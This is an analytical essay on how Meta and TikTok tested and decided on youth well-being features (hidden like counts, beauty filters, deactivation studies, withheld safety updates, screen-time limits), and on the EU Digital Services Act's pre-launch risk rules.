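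| Question about the past seven days | Counts visible | Counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How often did you compare your likes with other people's? | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| How much did you care about the number of likes? | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| How easy was it to see which posts were popular? | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| How good did you feel when looking at your feed? | 3.52 | 3.51 |

As Meta intended, Daisy reduced how often young people compared likes, by roughly 0.14 standard deviations. It did not measurably change how they felt while using Instagram, but the survey could reliably detect only differences of about 0.08 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. Older users felt slightly worse about their feeds in the third week, but the difference had gone by the seventh.

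A later and much larger survey had a similar result. Meta questioned about 100,000 people in March and April 2020, and about 15,000 of them answered a second time. The survey found that Daisy reduced negative social comparison by 2%.

Meta also tested hiding like counts on Facebook, but only in Australia. Sessions fell by 0.45%, and the effect on revenue was too uncertain to interpret. Teenagers in the test thought hidden counts were good for them and for others, much as teenagers on Instagram did. The research team still recommended against launching on Facebook, because like counts were "not a top concern for people". Teenagers made up only about 5% of Facebook's users, so their answers hardly affected the average.

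### From a default to an option

The team tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram on 3 March 2020. It admitted that the findings did not strongly support this and called the decision "a judgment call". It cited the enthusiasm of policy makers, journalists and academics as a reason to launch. A later document added a second option of blocking the launch because Daisy had missed commercial targets, including one for revenue.

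Users also had reasonable grounds to object to Daisy, because like counts help people choose what to look at. One person in the study said they might stop to read a meme with a hundred thousand likes but would otherwise scroll past it. Creators had concerns too.

Much of what outsiders know about the next stage comes from Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief for US school districts that are suing Meta and other platforms. The brief is advocacy, and the plaintiffs' lawyers chose which internal messages to quote. In one, Zuckerberg agreed that there was "something nice about not quantifying" likes but said he was "unconvinced" that a full launch would be positive. In another, an employee described Daisy as "pretty negative to FB metrics". According to a third, Instagram would need stronger evidence than it had brought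 to "the February Mark review".

Instagram did not launch Daisy in March. In May 2021 it released hidden like counts as a setting, off by default, and said that not seeing the counts was "beneficial for some, and annoying to others".

In the tests, users compared likes less, but their answers to the more general question showed no detectable change. The plaintiffs' lawyers therefore overstate the results when they write that Meta walked Daisy back "despite improving users' well-being". But Instagram's losses from Daisy were also modest. In January 2018 Facebook had accepted a fall of roughly 5% in time spent, which was many times larger. Daisy had larger effects on likes and comments, the kinds of interaction that the 2018 change was meant to increase.

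One employee wrote that the bar for well-being improvements "has been set too high to be achievable", and another doubted that Meta could ship any broad change for users' well-being if it could not ship this one. Someone on the growth team replied, "It's a social comparison app," and told colleagues to get used to it.

The default mattered most in the final design. Only 0.72% of users chose the new controls after launch, and among young Instagram users the figure was 3.48% between January 2023 and March 2025. If like comparison among those young users fell by the 0.20 points measured in the test, the average for all young users would fall by about 0.007 points. Those who choose the setting may benefit more than most, but they would have to benefit far more to make up the difference. Instagram's argument about choice is a good reason to provide a switch, but a weak reason to show the counts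 by default, since people who missed them could have turned them back on.

Meta made the same choice with Take a Break, a reminder to stop after 20 minutes that it considered in 2021. Staff predicted that fewer than 1% of teenagers would use it as an optional setting, and the adoption rate was 0.45%. According to Lieff Cabraser, the team could not test a version that was on by default for new teenage users. Leaders regarded it as a "one-way door", because withdrawing a safety feature after launch "looks really bad". Companies usually experiment freely because they can roll back a bad change, but here the expected embarrassment of a rollback was a reason not to run the experiment.

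### The cosmetic-surgery filters

Meta had less evidence when it made its decision on face-altering filters. Some smooth the skin, and others reshape the face in ways that would otherwise take plastic surgery. In October 2019 Meta temporarily banned the second kind and consulted 18 outside experts. A large majority recommended keeping these filters off the platform, citing known effects on body image and mental health. An internal literature review also linked editing selfies to eating disorders and to body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance.

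Several senior executives supported a ban, including Mosseri, who by then ran Instagram, and Fidji Simo, the head of Facebook. But according to a complaint by US states, described in Fortune (2023), Zuckerberg cancelled a meeting on the subject in early April 2020 and vetoed the proposal. The states allege that he dismissed the concerns as "paternalistic". Maryland Matters' *Meta admits it does 'very little' to keep underage users off its* reports that they also allege he said he had seen "no data" suggesting harm.

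Meta lifted the ban in May 2020. People could again make and share the filters, but Meta would not promote them in its gallery of effects. One executive wrote to Zuckerberg that lifting the ban was not "the right call given the risks", and mentioned having a teenage daughter who had been hospitalised twice, partly for body dysmorphia. Another warned that critics would rightly accuse the company of "putting growth over responsibility".

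Zuckerberg defended the decision before a Los Angeles jury in February 2026, in a case brought by a young woman who had often used the filters. According to Education Week (2026), he said there was not enough evidence of harm and that he had a "high bar" for blocking tools that let people express themselves. In testimony quoted by WYSU (2026), he called the rule a "balance" because people could use the filters but Meta would not recommend them. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta also decided not to create such filters itself.

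Free expression was one consideration at the time. An internal document listed "competitiveness/growth" among the main ones and predicted a loss "simply because any restriction is likely to reduce engagement if people go elsewhere". This was a guess, though probably a good one. The experts' view that the filters would harm vulnerable girls was also partly a judgement, but Zuckerberg wanted data before acting on it. The two sides disagreed largely about whether the burden of proof lay with those who wanted to restrict a popular tool or those who wanted to let teenagers use it.

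Zuckerberg had a point about the data, because a literature review and expert opinion cannot measure the effects of Instagram's own filters. Meta's survey of 100,000 people later linked sharing or viewing filtered selfies to feeling worse, but staff wrote their note on selfies and filters in August 2020, three months after the ban ended. The company could have first lifted the ban for a random group of users, then asked people with and without the filters about body image. That test would also have measured how much the ban reduced growth. In 2026 an order required Meta to hide like counts and bar these filters for teenagers.

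### Project Mercury

Daisy and the filters were single features, but in late 2019 Meta also designed a study of its products as a whole, code-named Project Mercury. The researchers planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month while a control group used them as normal. With help from the survey company Nielsen, they would combine questionnaires with the platforms' logs and data from participants' phones. They thought the design "much higher quality" than existing outside research and called it one of the company's first causal studies of how Facebook affects people's lives.

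Meta ran pilot tests first. According to slides from September 2020, participants who stopped using Facebook for a week said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves with others less. The plaintiffs' account of the pilot doesn't give the number of participants or the size of these effects.

Meta then ended the project, saying internally that the "existing media narrative around the company" had biased the answers. But Nick Clegg, then the head of global public policy, asked whether it was "really possible to claim that the effect is all due" to media coverage, and a researcher wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee worried that, if bad results leaked, Meta would look like the tobacco companies that withheld their research on cigarettes.

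The plaintiffs argue that Meta found causal evidence of harm, buried it and then misled Congress. In December 2020 the company answered "No" when senators asked whether it could determine if heavier use by teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression. The Mercury pilot does not directly contradict that answer, because its reported result is for people in general rather than teenage girls. The plaintiffs have a stronger argument when they cite Meta's surveys of teenagers, in which young people blamed Instagram for their anxiety and depression. Those surveys could not prove cause, but the senators had asked only about correlation.

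Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that the company stopped the Mercury study because its method was flawed and that the lawsuit relied on "cherry-picked quotes" (*Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram*, Reuters report in The Jakarta Post, 2025). The internal documents were not public then, and Meta had asked the court to strike them. The judge later let one of the school districts' cases proceed towards trial (*Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*). That ruling means there are factual disputes to try, but it does not settle why Meta stopped the study.

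### What other deactivation experiments found

If Mercury's results came only from a faulty method, better experiments should find no effect. The economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow helped run the two most useful ones, and *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2025) summarises both for general readers. For the first, published in 2020, they and two colleagues recruited 1,661 Facebook users and paid a random group of them to leave the site for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections.

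The deactivation study involved about 36,000 Facebook or Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. Researchers paid about 27% of them to stay off for six weeks, according to Wakerell-Cruz in *6-week Facebook, Instagram break linked to improved mental health*. The control group stayed off for only the first week, so the results in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* compare six weeks away with one.

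| Experiment | Time away | Improvement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 4 weeks | about 0.09 |
| Facebook, 2020 | 6 weeks, against 1 | 0.060 |
| Instagram, 2020 | 6 weeks, against 1 | 0.041 |

The 2018 figure is for a well-being index that included life satisfaction, and the 2020 figures are for an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Allcott and Gentzkow equate it to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Quitting was about a fifth as effective as an average psychological treatment such as cognitive behavioural therapy.

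The evidence for Facebook is stronger than the evidence for Instagram. A 2025 critique in Reason pointed out that the Instagram result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing several hypotheses. The separate Instagram effects on anxiety and depression were also indistinguishable from zero. This is a fair reason not to treat the Instagram result as settled, but it doesn't undermine the overall Facebook result.

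These experiments found effects on depression and anxiety in the same direction as the Mercury pilot, at least for Facebook. They do not confirm the size of the pilot's effects, which is unknown, or its findings on loneliness and social comparison, which the 2020 index did not include.

### Could participants simply have expected to feel better?

In its complaint about the media, Meta is describing an expectation effect. Unlike patients in a drug trial, who can take a placebo without knowing it, people who stop using Facebook know they have stopped. Someone who has read for years that social media causes depression may expect to feel better after leaving, and may report feeling better even if nothing has changed. The objection is serious because the measured effects are small enough that modest expectations could produce them.

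Some of the evidence doesn't fit that explanation well. After the 2018 experiment, people who had deactivated Facebook wanted it less, and they kept using it less after the payments stopped. Most of them agreed that deactivating had been good for them. But they were also more likely than the control group to think that people would miss Facebook if they used it less, according to a summary by CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service. People who were only repeating bad press would probably not have said that.

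An exploratory analysis of the 2020 data suggests that women under 25 accounted for the Instagram effect and people over 35 for the Facebook effect. Expectations might explain the Instagram result, since news coverage had concentrated on girls and young women, but they are a less obvious explanation for the Facebook result.

The control group in the 2020 experiment also helps a little. Its members had agreed to leave and had spent a week away, so they were more like the treatment group than people who had never tried quitting would have been. But participants still knew whether they had returned or were still away, and no deactivation study has fully removed this problem.

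Meta's researchers could have reduced the expectation problem by asking participants beforehand what they expected, then checking whether only those who expected to feel better did. Mercury's full design already included phone and platform data, which would have shown changes in behaviour, such as late-night use, regardless of what participants had read in the news. Pilots are meant to find such weaknesses before the main study. The problem was a good reason to distrust the one-week pilot, but not to cancel the month-long experiment that could have tested it.

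Meta also did not reject the method in general. From early 2020, its own researchers worked with outside academics on the large election experiment, which used the same basic design and also relied on what people said about their feelings. Because Meta was involved, that study was not wholly independent of the company, but its result is harder for Meta to dismiss.

### Who takes part, and what an average hides

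Participants in these experiments are volunteers who will give up an app for money. Random assignment makes the comparison among them fair, but they may still differ from other users. Someone who cannot bear to leave Instagram for a month, perhaps a compulsive user, will not sign up. People who already suspect that Facebook is bad for them may be especially willing to leave, which would bias the results in the opposite direction. Allcott and Gentzkow add that they do not know what the effects would be for minors, who are at the centre of the lawsuits against Meta.

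Other features of the design may make the effects look smaller than they are. Participants left only one platform and spent much of the time they saved on other apps, including other social media. Their friends also stayed online. A teenager who leaves alone may miss invitations and jokes, and would miss far fewer if the whole class left together.

The average could also come from very different patterns of harm. An improvement of 0.041 standard deviations might mean that everyone gained a tiny amount, or that 5% of people gained 0.82 standard deviations, a large change in mood, while the other 95% gained nothing. Some people may even have felt worse, for instance because the app was their main contact with friends, which would have offset part of other people's gains. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases directly, because nobody could be both on and off Instagram over the same six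 weeks.

Researchers can compare subgroups chosen in advance, such as women under 25 or people who report losing sleep, but a team that tests enough subgroups will eventually find an effect by chance. The 2020 result for young women is therefore a strong reason to run another study, but weaker evidence on its own.

### What a launch committee could learn

A deactivation study measures the effect of the whole current product. If people feel better after leaving Instagram, the cause could be like counts, filters, notifications, the ranking of the feed or the hours spent on a phone. A committee deciding whether to hide like counts cannot get the answer from such a study. It also cannot assume that each feature accounts for a small share of the total effect, because harmful features may be offsetting useful ones.

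The study can still help the committee judge how large a survey needs to be. If leaving Instagram improves mood by 0.041 standard deviations, a survey needs about 9,300 answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If a single feature had a tenth of that effect, the survey would need about 930,000 in each group. Daisy's survey had about 2,700 younger users per group, which would have given it roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect on general mood as large as that of quitting Instagram. The flat result on its well-being question is therefore very weak evidence about whether Daisy worked, and a committee that required a clear improvement on that question was requiring a result the survey was very unlikely to show.

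More specific questions are a better guide to individual features. The Mercury pilot found that people compared themselves with others less after leaving Facebook, and the Daisy tests found that young Instagram users compared likes less when the counts were hidden. The studies covered different apps and different kinds of comparison, so neither proves the other. Together they would have given Meta a better case for hiding the counts by default than the Daisy survey alone. The Mercury slides were ready eight months before Instagram released the option to hide like counts, which was off by default.

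A committee also has to decide how much harm to allow in each group. Lieff Cabraser cites a technical document under which a change to Meta's ranking could worsen safety by 0.24% for teenagers but only 0.1% for users in general. The reason may be statistical, since results for a smaller group are noisier and a tight limit would block harmless changes by chance. But the limit is still looser for the group that Meta's own research had found to be at greater risk. Testing teenagers in larger numbers or for longer would reduce the noise without relaxing the limit.

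Meta has shown that it can isolate one feature for years. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) used a Facebook experiment that had kept ads out of a random group's feeds for nine years. The researchers measured how much users valued Facebook through a deactivation experiment that gave people a financial reason to answer honestly. Among 53,083 users, the value did not differ significantly between those who saw ads and those who did not. Several of the researchers worked at Meta.

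Meta could run a similar backtest on like counts or filters, but it would need a different outcome measure, because the price people demand for leaving an app is a bad measure of compulsive use. Someone who cannot stop may ask for more money than someone who merely enjoys the app, and this would be recorded as greater value. Questions about sleep, body image and failed attempts to cut down would be less precise than a price, but with them compulsive use would at least be counted as a problem.

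## TikTok's tests of a safety update and a screen-time limit

A backtest is harder to defend when it withholds a safety feature. In 2021 TikTok changed the algorithm for its main "For You" feed to break up filter bubbles, the runs of similar videos that users get once the algorithm has learned what holds their attention. The update targeted bubbles on potentially harmful subjects, such as sadness and extreme dieting. In December 2021 TikTok said publicly that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of such videos, but it did not say that it would withhold the update from about 10% of its US users, some 15 million people.

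Bloomberg Businessweek revealed the test in August 2026, citing a confidential 14-page review that TikTok wrote in March 2023. According to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users*, the test ran for up to a year, and TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness", roughly how well the app keeps people using it. The review's explanation, quoted in Carville's *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (2026), was that TikTok had tried to strike "a delicate balance" between keeping users safe and measuring how the update affected daily active users and other core metrics.

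### The internal review

TikTok compiled the review after Businessweek asked about teen safety. The review covers the account of a 16-year-old boy in New York who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok had randomly placed his account in the control group on 25 January. The reviewers examined the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks, an average of 540 a day. They found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but did not break TikTok's rules, and that almost 10% broke them. They wrote that TikTok's protections against filter bubbles "did not take effect on this user by design".

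These findings show that the test left him without a protection aimed at the kind of feed he had. They do not show what he would have seen with the update, and they cannot show that the videos or the test caused his death. TikTok needed something like the update because most of the videos were acceptable on their own. Moderators could have removed every rule-breaking video and left nearly three-quarters of his feed unchanged.

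It is also unclear whether he lost a protection or never had it. The Next Web describes users whom TikTok kept on the old version, while Carville describes a safeguard that TikTok switched off. The difference matters because taking away a working protection is harder to defend than making someone wait for a new one.

The reviewers recommended shrinking the control group to less than 1% of users and running the test for seven days. They noted that even a 1% group would leave "at least 1.8 million US users" without the update.

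TikTok replied that the test was routine and that it has since refined its testing. It has also answered a lawsuit by New York's attorney general, Letitia James, who added the backtest to her complaint in 2026. Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026) reports that the company confirmed in a court filing that some users may keep "the original experience" during a test, but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them. The control group was no less safe than on the day before the update, but if the update worked at all, it was less safe than the other 90% of users.

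A former leader of a TikTok trust and safety team, who worked there during the test, told Bloomberg he had not known about it. He did not object to A/B tests in general, but he thought this control group was too large, and that TikTok should have kept minors out of it and left suicide videos and similar content out of the test. The company did not directly answer these criticisms.

### When withholding a safety change becomes unjustifiable

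Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal called TikTok's decision "depraved" in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026). They accepted that companies commonly test whether safety measures work, but objected mainly to what TikTok was measuring and to the presence of minors.

Safety changes can fail or backfire. A filter that reduces the number of sad videos might also hide those in which people describe recovering. A company that gives a change to everyone at once can only compare the weeks before with the weeks after, and school holidays or a news event can easily have a larger effect than the change itself. Facebook turned off its own safety measures for some users and so learned what those measures achieved.

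Doctors testing a treatment face the same problem, and they usually justify a control group by equipoise, which means real uncertainty among experts about which group will do better. TikTok had little uncertainty about the danger. In a 2020 presentation, staff warned that filter bubbles "can serve potentially harmful content expeditiously" (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024, *States probed TikTok for years*). One employee with a test account reached a "negative" bubble in 20 minutes and felt sadder as a result.

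TikTok may have been much less sure that its remedy worked, and that could justify a control group for a while. Uncertainty about daily active users doesn't justify one in the same way, because it concerns the company's interests and not the user's. A medical ethics committee would not let a hospital withhold a promising treatment to measure its effect on revenue. TikTok could answer that managers often refuse a safety change until somebody has measured its effect on the business, so the measurement eventually helps users. That argument is weaker after a launch, and about 90% of US users were already getting the update.

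**Stopping rules.** In many large medical trials, an independent committee reviews the results while the trial is running and recommends ending it early if one group is clearly doing worse. The threshold has to be strict because repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm. Checking five times at the usual 5% significance level gives about a 14% chance of at least one, so one common rule requires a difference that chance would produce less than once in a thousand trials.

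TikTok could have met even that threshold quickly. If, to use invented numbers, 1% of users on the old feed and 0.8% on the new one fell into a harmful filter bubble in a given week, about 76,000 people in each group would give an 80% chance of passing the strict test. TikTok's control group was roughly 200 times that size. The comparison also wouldn't have needed a year, since TikTok staff wrote in another internal document that users enter filter bubbles after 30 minutes in one sitting.

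The extra people and months make the measurement of app use more precise. If 60% of users open the app on a given day, a test with a control group of 15 million can detect a change of about 0.04 percentage points in that share. With a control group of 1.5 million, the smallest detectable change would be about 0.11 points. The size of the test therefore fits the reason TikTok's reviewers gave for it. TikTok may also have measured exposure to harmful videos, and the senators asked for those results.

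The reviewers' seven-day limit would have greatly reduced the risk to users. But a company that tests a safety change for a week may see only an early fall in use, like the temporary one at YouTube after it demoted tabloid-style videos, and abandon the change. So a short test is safe for users only if the company has already decided to keep the change unless it fails as a safety measure. Meta's 2026 settlement with US states also has a clause on safety tests of limited duration.

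The former safety manager wanted no minors in the control group, but US federal rules for medical research generally allow studies on children if the risk is minimal or the child may benefit directly. A parent must give permission, and usually the child must agree too. When researchers excluded children more often, doctors had to prescribe them drugs that had been tested only in adults.

TikTok faced a version of this trade-off. If it had given the update to all teenagers at once, it would have had no random comparison for the users it had most reason to worry about. It could instead have given them the update in random order, with nobody waiting more than a week, and compared the first to receive it with the last.

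In the United States, federal rules require a committee outside the research team to approve federally funded research and trials of drugs and medical devices before they begin, but generally don't require this for a private company's product tests. The European Union requires the largest platforms to assess some risks before a launch, a duty that was later at issue with TikTok's reward scheme. The senators asked whether TikTok had assessed the risk to minors before it started testing. Even in a brief review, an outside reviewer would probably have raised the former manager's objections, since all of them could be seen in the plan.

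### A reset button that did nothing

New York also alleges that TikTok ran placebo tests of "Algo Refresh", a button it introduced in 2023 to let users reset their recommendations. Novak Jones (2026), in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*, reports the state's claim that thousands of users, including teenagers and children, pressed the button and got a version that changed nothing. TikTok allegedly compared time on the site and advertising revenue between these users and those with the working version.

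A placebo has a scientific use here, because people who believe they have a fresh feed may behave differently even if the videos are the same, just as people who quit Facebook may feel better because they expect to. But patients in a placebo trial have agreed that they might get a dummy pill. These users had asked for a way out of their recommendations and had good reason to think they had found one, so they may not have tried anything else, such as blocking accounts or taking a break from the app.

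According to the lawsuit, a TikTok product manager for digital well-being made a similar objection at the time, writing that the feature was about transparency and control and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that". TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to see how they work in the real world.

According to the State of Hawai‘i's *Complaint; Summons* (2025), another lawsuit against the company, the working version of the reset lasts for only 200 videos, after which the algorithm goes back to using everything the person did before pressing the button.

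### The 60-minute limit

In March 2023 TikTok introduced a default screen-time limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18. After 60 minutes, they can keep watching by entering a passcode. They can also raise the limit to two hours or turn it off.

Details of how TikTok judged this tool became public by accident. In October 2024 Kentucky's attorney general filed a complaint with faulty redactions, and Kentucky Public Radio recovered about 30 pages of hidden material by copying and pasting the text. A judge then sealed the complaint. State lawyers chose its quotations, so they need the same caution as the messages in the school districts' brief against Meta.

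TikTok had some evidence that people wanted help. In February 2020 it asked more than 2,300 users how much they agreed with the statement "I spend too much time on TikTok", and the average answer was 4.0 out of 5. The State of Hawai‘i also cites internal figures showing that 19% of users aged 13 to 15, and 25% of those aged 16 or 17, were active between midnight and 5 a.m. TikTok's own researchers had linked compulsive use to anxiety and lost sleep.

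The Associated Press' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that in TikTok's experiment, the limit reduced teenagers' average use by 1.4%, from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok had chosen three measures of success, which did not include reducing teenagers' screen time. The first was whether media coverage of the tool was "improving public trust" in the app. The company planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%, and an executive, Zhu Wenjia, approved the feature only on condition that it barely affected core metrics.

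Hawaii's lawyers describe a similar guardrail metric for several other safety features, under which minors' time on the app could fall by at most 5%. Applied to the average in the experiment, these percentages give the following figures:

| | Average minutes a day |
|---|---|
| Before the limit | 108.5 |
| With the limit | 107 |
| After a 5% fall, the most allowed for several safety features | 103.1 |
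| After a 10% fall, the point at which TikTok would rethink the limit | 97.7 |
| If no teenager went over 60 minutes | 60 or less |

If the tool had kept users within the limit, average use would have fallen by at least 45%, more than four times the drop that would have led TikTok to redesign it. TikTok's conditions therefore ruled out an effective limit before the experiment began. They also did not require any minimum reduction in use, and the states say TikTok did not revisit the tool after finding that it had so little effect.

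More charitable readings are possible. A sudden large fall might mean that teenagers were opening new accounts with false ages, which would be a good reason to review the design. The average fall of 1.5 minutes could also hide a real benefit, since it would result if 3% of teenagers cut their use by 50 minutes and nobody else changed. And a prompt might help some people feel more in control without reducing their total time. TikTok could have checked these possibilities with usage logs and a short survey, but not with media coverage.

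Other evidence makes the charitable readings less likely. A product manager wrote of the screen-time tools, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." Another employee said the aim was to contribute to daily active users and retention. In 2020, TikTok introduced a dashboard showing people their screen time. Staff did not expect it to change use much, and they later found that it had no effect on minors, who they said "do not have executive function to control their screen time". An executive said the videos urging people to take a break were a good talking point with policymakers but "not altogether effective".

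Alex Haurek, a TikTok spokesman, said that the Kentucky complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". Context could well change the meaning of a chat message, but it is harder to see how it would change the result of the experiment. If it does, TikTok could publish the full study. In the same statement, Haurek said that TikTok had voluntarily introduced safeguards, including default screen-time limits, and that it stood by them.

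## TikTok Lite and the European duty to assess risk before launch

TikTok set its own conditions for the screen-time limit, and outsiders learned of them only because Kentucky's redactions failed. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) removes part of that discretion by requiring the largest platforms to assess the risks of some new features before launch. In 2024 TikTok withdrew a rewards scheme after the European Commission, the EU's executive, objected that TikTok had launched it without this assessment.

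### What the Act requires

The DSA, formally *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), places its strictest duties on platforms with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these platforms to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks of their services at least once a year. These risks include serious harm to users' physical and mental well-being, and platforms must consider how their recommender systems contribute to them. They must also assess the risks before deploying any function "likely to have a critical impact" on them. Article 35 requires platforms to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

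The pre-launch assessment is a release gate that a company passes by assessing the risks and submitting a report. The company does not need the Commission's permission to launch.

The company pays an independent auditor to check its compliance at least once a year. It sends its risk assessment, its mitigation measures and the audit report to the European Commission and to the regulator in the country where it has its EU base, which for both TikTok and Meta is Ireland. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules. It can also fine a company up to 1% for failing to answer a demand for information, plus up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. In urgent cases the Commission can also order interim measures, such as suspending a feature while it investigates.

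### Points for watching

In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a version of its app for slow connections, in France and Spain. Users could earn points for watching videos, liking them, following creators, inviting friends and logging in every day. They could exchange the points for gift cards from companies such as Amazon, or for virtual coins to give to creators. The fullest public account of what followed the launch is the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 5 sierpnia 2024 r* (2024), the Polish version of a summary of its decision in the EU's Official Journal.

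Each of these tasks raises an engagement metric, so TikTok Lite was rewarding people for raising its metrics, whereas a ranking formula raises them by choosing what people see. The rewards also made the metrics less informative, since a like that earns points is poor evidence that the user enjoyed the video.

TikTok had added some safeguards. ABC News' *TikTok agrees to withdraw rewards feature after EU raised concerns* reports that only adults who had verified their age could earn rewards, for at most an hour of videos a day, and that TikTok capped the rewards at the equivalent of one euro. The time limit applied only to the rewards, so users could keep watching after an hour. The login task also gave them a reason to open the app every day even if they didn't want to watch anything, though such small sums may not have changed most people's habits much. The Commission also suspected that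 TikTok's age checks did not work.

On 17 April the Commission told TikTok to hand over its risk assessment within 24 hours, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*. TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings, extended the deadline to the next day and said it intended to suspend the rewards across the EU. It gave TikTok until 24 April to argue against the suspension. TikTok submitted a risk assessment on 23 April, as Table.Media's *DSA* (2024) reported, and voluntarily suspended the rewards the next day.

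### The dispute over "critical impact"

TikTok had examined the scheme before launch. *Document related to the COMMISSION DECISION of 5.8.2024 Tik Tok* (Mateescu, 2025), a request to the Commission for a copy of TikTok's "Critical Impact Risk Assessment" dated 31 March 2024, quotes the passage of the decision that mentions it. From this preliminary analysis, TikTok concluded that the rewards should not have a critical impact and that the law therefore did not require a full assessment. The Commission disagreed because it thought the scheme combined several ways of keeping people in the app and was likely to have a critical impact on problematic use and behavioural addiction.

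The two sides disagreed about whether the duty to assess risk before launch applied, and TikTok had initially made that decision itself. Some preliminary check is unavoidable, because writing a full report on every new button would produce thousands that nobody would read. EU planning law has a similar check to decide which building projects need a full environmental assessment, but a public authority makes that decision. Under the DSA, the company decides first and the Commission may object later.

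The Commission also put the burden of proof on TikTok. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, said in the European Commission's *La Comisión incoa un procedimiento contra TikTok* (2024) that he was ready to suspend the scheme unless TikTok provided convincing evidence that it was safe. Missing data therefore counted against the launch, whereas Zuckerberg wanted data on harm before restricting cosmetic-surgery filters when Meta's executives argued about them in 2020. Neither TikTok nor the Commission has published a measurement of how the rewards affected people's use of the app, so the case shows how the rule works but not whether the scheme was harmful.

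### Why the case took only 105 days

On 22 July TikTok offered to withdraw the scheme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get round the withdrawal. On 5 August the Commission made both commitments binding. This was the first DSA case the Commission had closed, and it did so 105 days after opening it, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024).

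The Act sets no deadline for these proceedings. Their length depends on how complex the case is, how far the company cooperates and how it uses its rights of defence, as EU Law Radar's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2025) explains. All three factors favoured a quick ending here. The Commission's main complaint was about a missing assessment, so it did not have to establish how many people the rewards had harmed. TikTok would gain nothing by drawing out the investigation, because the threatened suspension would keep the scheme off in the meantime. The scheme was also only a trial in two countries, which TikTok could end without changing its main app.

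In return, the Commission closed the case without finding a breach or imposing a fine, Communications Daily (2024) reported, and TikTok admitted nothing. No court therefore had to decide what "critical impact" means. The decision partly defines the term, since it treats a feature that directly rewards regular or longer use of TikTok as one that may have a critical impact. TikTok must tell the Commission before it launches such a feature in the EU.

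The Commission also concluded that extra safeguards could not have fixed the scheme, because the risk came from its basic design. That conclusion is reasonable for a programme meant to pay people for using an app, but the Commission would need much more evidence to make the same argument about a feature that many people use without trouble.

A feature is also hard to assess before anyone has used it. The best way to find out whether rewards lead to compulsive use is a randomised experiment on real users, but the assessment has to come before deployment. The Act does not define deployment, so it is unclear whether a test on 1% of users would count as deployment. A company could review existing research, then run a small test in which it also asks users about their sleep and their control over use. A launch in two whole countries is hard to defend as that kind of test, especially without a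 published plan to measure harm.

### The slower cases on addictive design

The Commission already had another case open against TikTok over the addictive design of its main app and the "rabbit holes" in its feed, which TikTok's own staff called filter bubbles. It opened a comparable case against Meta in May 2024. Both cases have moved far more slowly than the dispute over rewards.

| Subject | Opened | Outcome | Days |
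|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite rewards | 22 April 2024 | Binding withdrawal, 5 August 2024 | 105 |
| TikTok's addictive design | 19 February 2024 | Preliminary findings, 6 February 2026 | 718 |
| Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram | 16 May 2024 | Preliminary findings, 10 July 2026 | 785 |
| Rabbit holes in TikTok's feed | 19 February 2024 | Preliminary findings, 6 November 2026 | 991 |

In its February findings, the Commission argued that infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's highly personalised recommender system constantly reward people with new videos, which encourages them to keep scrolling on "autopilot". The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) adds that TikTok, in its own risk assessment, disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people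 open it.

Night-time use is a sensible measure, given the late-night sessions that Cheng and colleagues found among Facebook's problem users. In a risk assessment, a company can check whether a feature increases late-night use across a large group without identifying individual compulsive users. TikTok was already counting how many teenagers were active after midnight.

The Commission also found TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, and TikTok's own experiment with the 60-minute limit supports that finding. The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll "over time", introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system.

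*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means. Its parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, so a fine of 6% would be about $11 billion. The redesign might cost more than the fine in the long run, because it would affect the main feed.

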